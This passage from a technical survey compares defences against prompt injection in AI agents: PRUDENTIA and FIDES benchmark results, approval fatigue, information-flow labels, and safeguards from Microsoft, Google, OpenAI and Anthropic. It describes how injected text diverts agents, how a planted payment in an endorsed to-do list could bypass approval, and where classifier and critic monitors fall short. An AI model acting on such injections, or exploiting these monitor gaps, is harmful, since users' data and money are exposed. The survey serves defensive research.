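2. Before the planner opens a variable with untrusted data, its instructions tell it to write a plan. The plan explains why it can't use the quarantined model instead and lists the consequential actions that will follow.
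3. If more than one such action will follow, the planner asks the user to endorse the data. If the user agrees, the software relabels the data as trusted, and the agent can continue without further questions.
4. If at most one will follow, the planner opens the data without endorsement. The context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve that one action.

For a to-do list with ten items, endorsement requires one decision instead of ten approvals. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The planner determined that it only had to display information, so it opened the data and finished the task with no further input from the user.

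PRUDENTIA makes these choices through its prompt and two tools, and leaves FIDES's label checks unchanged. A bad plan can therefore cause needless questions or a failed task, but it can't make the software skip a required approval. The planner can only request an endorsement, whereas in Randori, the agent by Garby and colleagues, the model decides what to endorse.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs.

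| Model | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, PRUDENTIA | HITL load, FIDES | HITL load, PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's main claims are that PRUDENTIA completes up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without intervention and needs up to 1.9 times fewer interventions. The first figure is a difference of nine percentage points with o3-mini, and the second comes from o4-mini. The gains with GPT-5, reported only in the appendix, were much larger. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both measures. PRUDENTIA's prompt contains several pages of rules about variables and endorsement, and Kolluri and colleagues found that reasoning models handled this kind of complexity better.

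The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents with PRUDENTIA and 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES, depending on the suite. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs.

PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Injections diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no interventions. The ordinary agent had to ask before every click, so it needed an average of one to almost four approvals per task.

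WASP is an easy test of autonomy, though. The user only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which it can do without reading what strangers have written. PRUDENTIA never had to choose between endorsement and approval on WASP. Kolluri and colleagues expect FIDES to do about as well there.

### Approval fatigue and poisoned documents

No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo tests of PRUDENTIA, but this result depends partly on the assumption that a person would recognise and reject any action caused by an injection. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see too many security prompts start to approve them without thinking, which researchers call approval fatigue or confirmation fatigue.

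Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that this problem is severe. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response.

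Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace most manual approvals with the classifier. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because mistakes in the test environment could not damage their own projects. Even so, most testers missed the dangerous command early in the sessions, before fatigue could have had much effect. This weakens the case for PRUDENTIA's approach, which should reduce fatigue by asking fewer questions.

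People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This could be a reason to ask users for a single endorsement instead of ten approvals, but a user may reject a plan because it's a poor way to write the program, without having thought about security.

Endorsing a text is also harder to do safely than approving a single action. Suppose an attacker has added a payment to the emailed to-do list. With separate approvals, the user sees a request to pay a particular person a particular amount, whereas a user who endorses the list has to notice the planted line among the others before the agent acts on any of them. If the user misses it and endorses the list, the software treats the whole text as trusted, so the payment satisfies the trusted-action policy and the agent can make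 it without asking the user again.

Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar one-time permission for private data, because whether sharing such data is appropriate depends on the situation. The same objection seems to apply to endorsement. A user may be happy for an agent to follow a colleague's list when it schedules meetings, but not when it makes payments. A system could combine endorsement with a separate approval for payments, but the user would then have to answer another question.

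The design of the prompts also matters, because an attacker may be able to influence the text that the user sees in them. The attacker can't prevent PRUDENTIA from showing a prompt, since the labels determine when one is necessary. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts should show where the data came from and how the software has labelled it, but they leave the design and testing of such prompts to future work.

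### What developers have to change

The defences also differ in how much of a working agent an organisation has to rebuild and in who has to supply the labels and rules.

| Defence | Change to the agent | Source of labels | Source of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design patterns | Redesign it around particular tasks | None needed | Developers fix the allowed actions and answer formats |
| CaMeL | Replace the loop with a program and an interpreter | Interpreter, from each tool's results | Developers write a policy for each tool |
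| FIDES | Keep the loop, add label tracking, variables and a quarantined model | Tool providers or developers | Tool providers or developers |
| RTBAS | Keep the loop, add a screener and redaction | Developers | Developers |
| AttriGuard | Keep the loop, add a second run before each call | None needed | None needed |
| Progent | Keep the loop, add a check before each call | None needed | A model for each task, plus the organisation's fixed rules |

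AttriGuard needs the least preparation but offers no guarantee. Labels need more work because the agent's developers often don't control the tools. Many agents connect to outside services through the MCP standard, and the people who run a service usually know best who can read or edit its data.

Microsoft proposes sending labels in the metadata of MCP messages, where software that doesn't use labels can ignore them. A service can publish policies for its tools in the same way. Each policy returns one of three decisions: allow, deny or ask a person. Microsoft's example is a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel.

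1. If the agent decided to post the message in a trusted context, the policy allows it.
2. Otherwise, the policy looks up the channel's members. If all of them may read the message's contents, it allows the message.
3. If some may not, the software asks the user and names the people who would gain access.

The question in the third step tells the user what is at stake, which an ordinary request to approve a message does not.

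Microsoft built a gateway that adds labels for services that supply none. For each tool, a developer has to supply a labelling function, describe the structure of the results, and choose or write a policy. Existing tool descriptions can provide default labels and policies. For instance, a policy could always allow a tool that only reads data within a closed system, but allow a web search only if the search terms are public, because a search can leak data. Destructive tools might always need the user's approval.

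### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework on May 20, 2026, as an experimental feature for Python. Developers turn it on by adding a configuration object to the agent. For each tool, they can specify whether it may run in an untrusted context and how confidential the data it sends may be.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Enforce policies | On |
| Hide untrusted tool results from the main model | On |
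| Response to a policy violation | Block the call |
| Ask the user instead of blocking | Off |
| Label for tool results that have none | Untrusted and public |
| Model for reading hidden data | None |
| Record blocked calls | On |

The last label default restricts untrusted content but doesn't prevent leaks. If a developer forgets to label the calendar tool, the software treats its entries as untrusted and public. The entries can't trigger protected actions, but the confidentiality check won't stop the agent from sending them to a stranger. Microsoft's release announcement describes an even weaker default, in which unlabelled tools count as trusted and public, so developers may want to check what their installed version does.

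The agent also needs a second model to interpret hidden data. Until a developer supplies one, the quarantined query tool returns only placeholder text.

The framework's confidentiality labels are simpler than those in the FIDES paper, with three levels (public, private and user identity) instead of sets of readers. An email tool can accept or refuse private data, but the levels alone can't express that John Doe may read a calendar entry but Ana may not.

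Developers can start with a dry run, in which the software tracks labels but blocks nothing, to find out how often the policies would interfere with normal work. They can also have the software request approval instead of blocking. These requests show the tool and the label that caused the violation, and Microsoft calls them coarse.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has experimental support for labels, but users must switch it on. The feature enforces policies for selected GitHub tools and doesn't yet cover other MCP services.

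### Measures in other companies' agents

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have documented simpler limits on where their agents can act and what they can send. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google restricts an agent in Chrome to two lists of sites for each task, one of sites it may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A component that does not see web content decides which sites belong on the lists. Another check lets the agent open a web address written by the model only if the address is already known and public, since a new address could contain private data. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

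Google Workspace also gives each automated workflow in its Studio product its own identity, with only some of the owner's permissions. A workflow that sends email through Gmail can't open the owner's files in Google Drive, so an injection can't make it leak them. An injection could still make the workflow misuse Gmail, because the workflow needs that access to send email.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, which is designed to detect when ChatGPT's agent would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. For links, OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking user data through the URL itself. The linked page may still contain false information or harmful instructions.

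OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents Lockdown Mode as a stricter, optional setting for users at higher risk. *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that it disables certain tools an attacker could use to extract data, and that a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement determines which ones. *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Users who turn it on lose some web access and connections to other services.

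All three companies also use measures that depend on a model's judgement. In Chrome, the planning model reads web pages directly, but a separate model called the User Alignment Critic can veto its actions. The critic receives only a summary of each proposed action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Parker credits the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Unlike CaMeL, the critic has no program to enforce and no tags to check. It would probably reject an unrelated bank transfer, but it has little information that would help it detect a false price in an otherwise normal purchase.

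Chrome also asks the user to confirm some actions. Fixed rules make it ask before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to" pause before making purchases or sending messages. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes a similar design for businesses, in which a person approves the action before the agent finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email.

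Google Cloud lets customers write rules for their agents in ordinary language. A policy engine interprets those rules for each proposed tool call, using the user's request and the conversation so far. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the engine uses the design by Tsai and Bagdasarian. Their research system, Conseca, kept untrusted data away from the model that wrote its rules. If the conversation that Google's engine reads includes tool results, an attacker could try to influence its decisions through an injection in those results.

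Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as a safe alternative, but one that developers must configure for each new capability. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but this depends on the classifier recognising such calls.

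Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves. Willison wants stronger protection for coding agents that run unattended, and recommends a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys.
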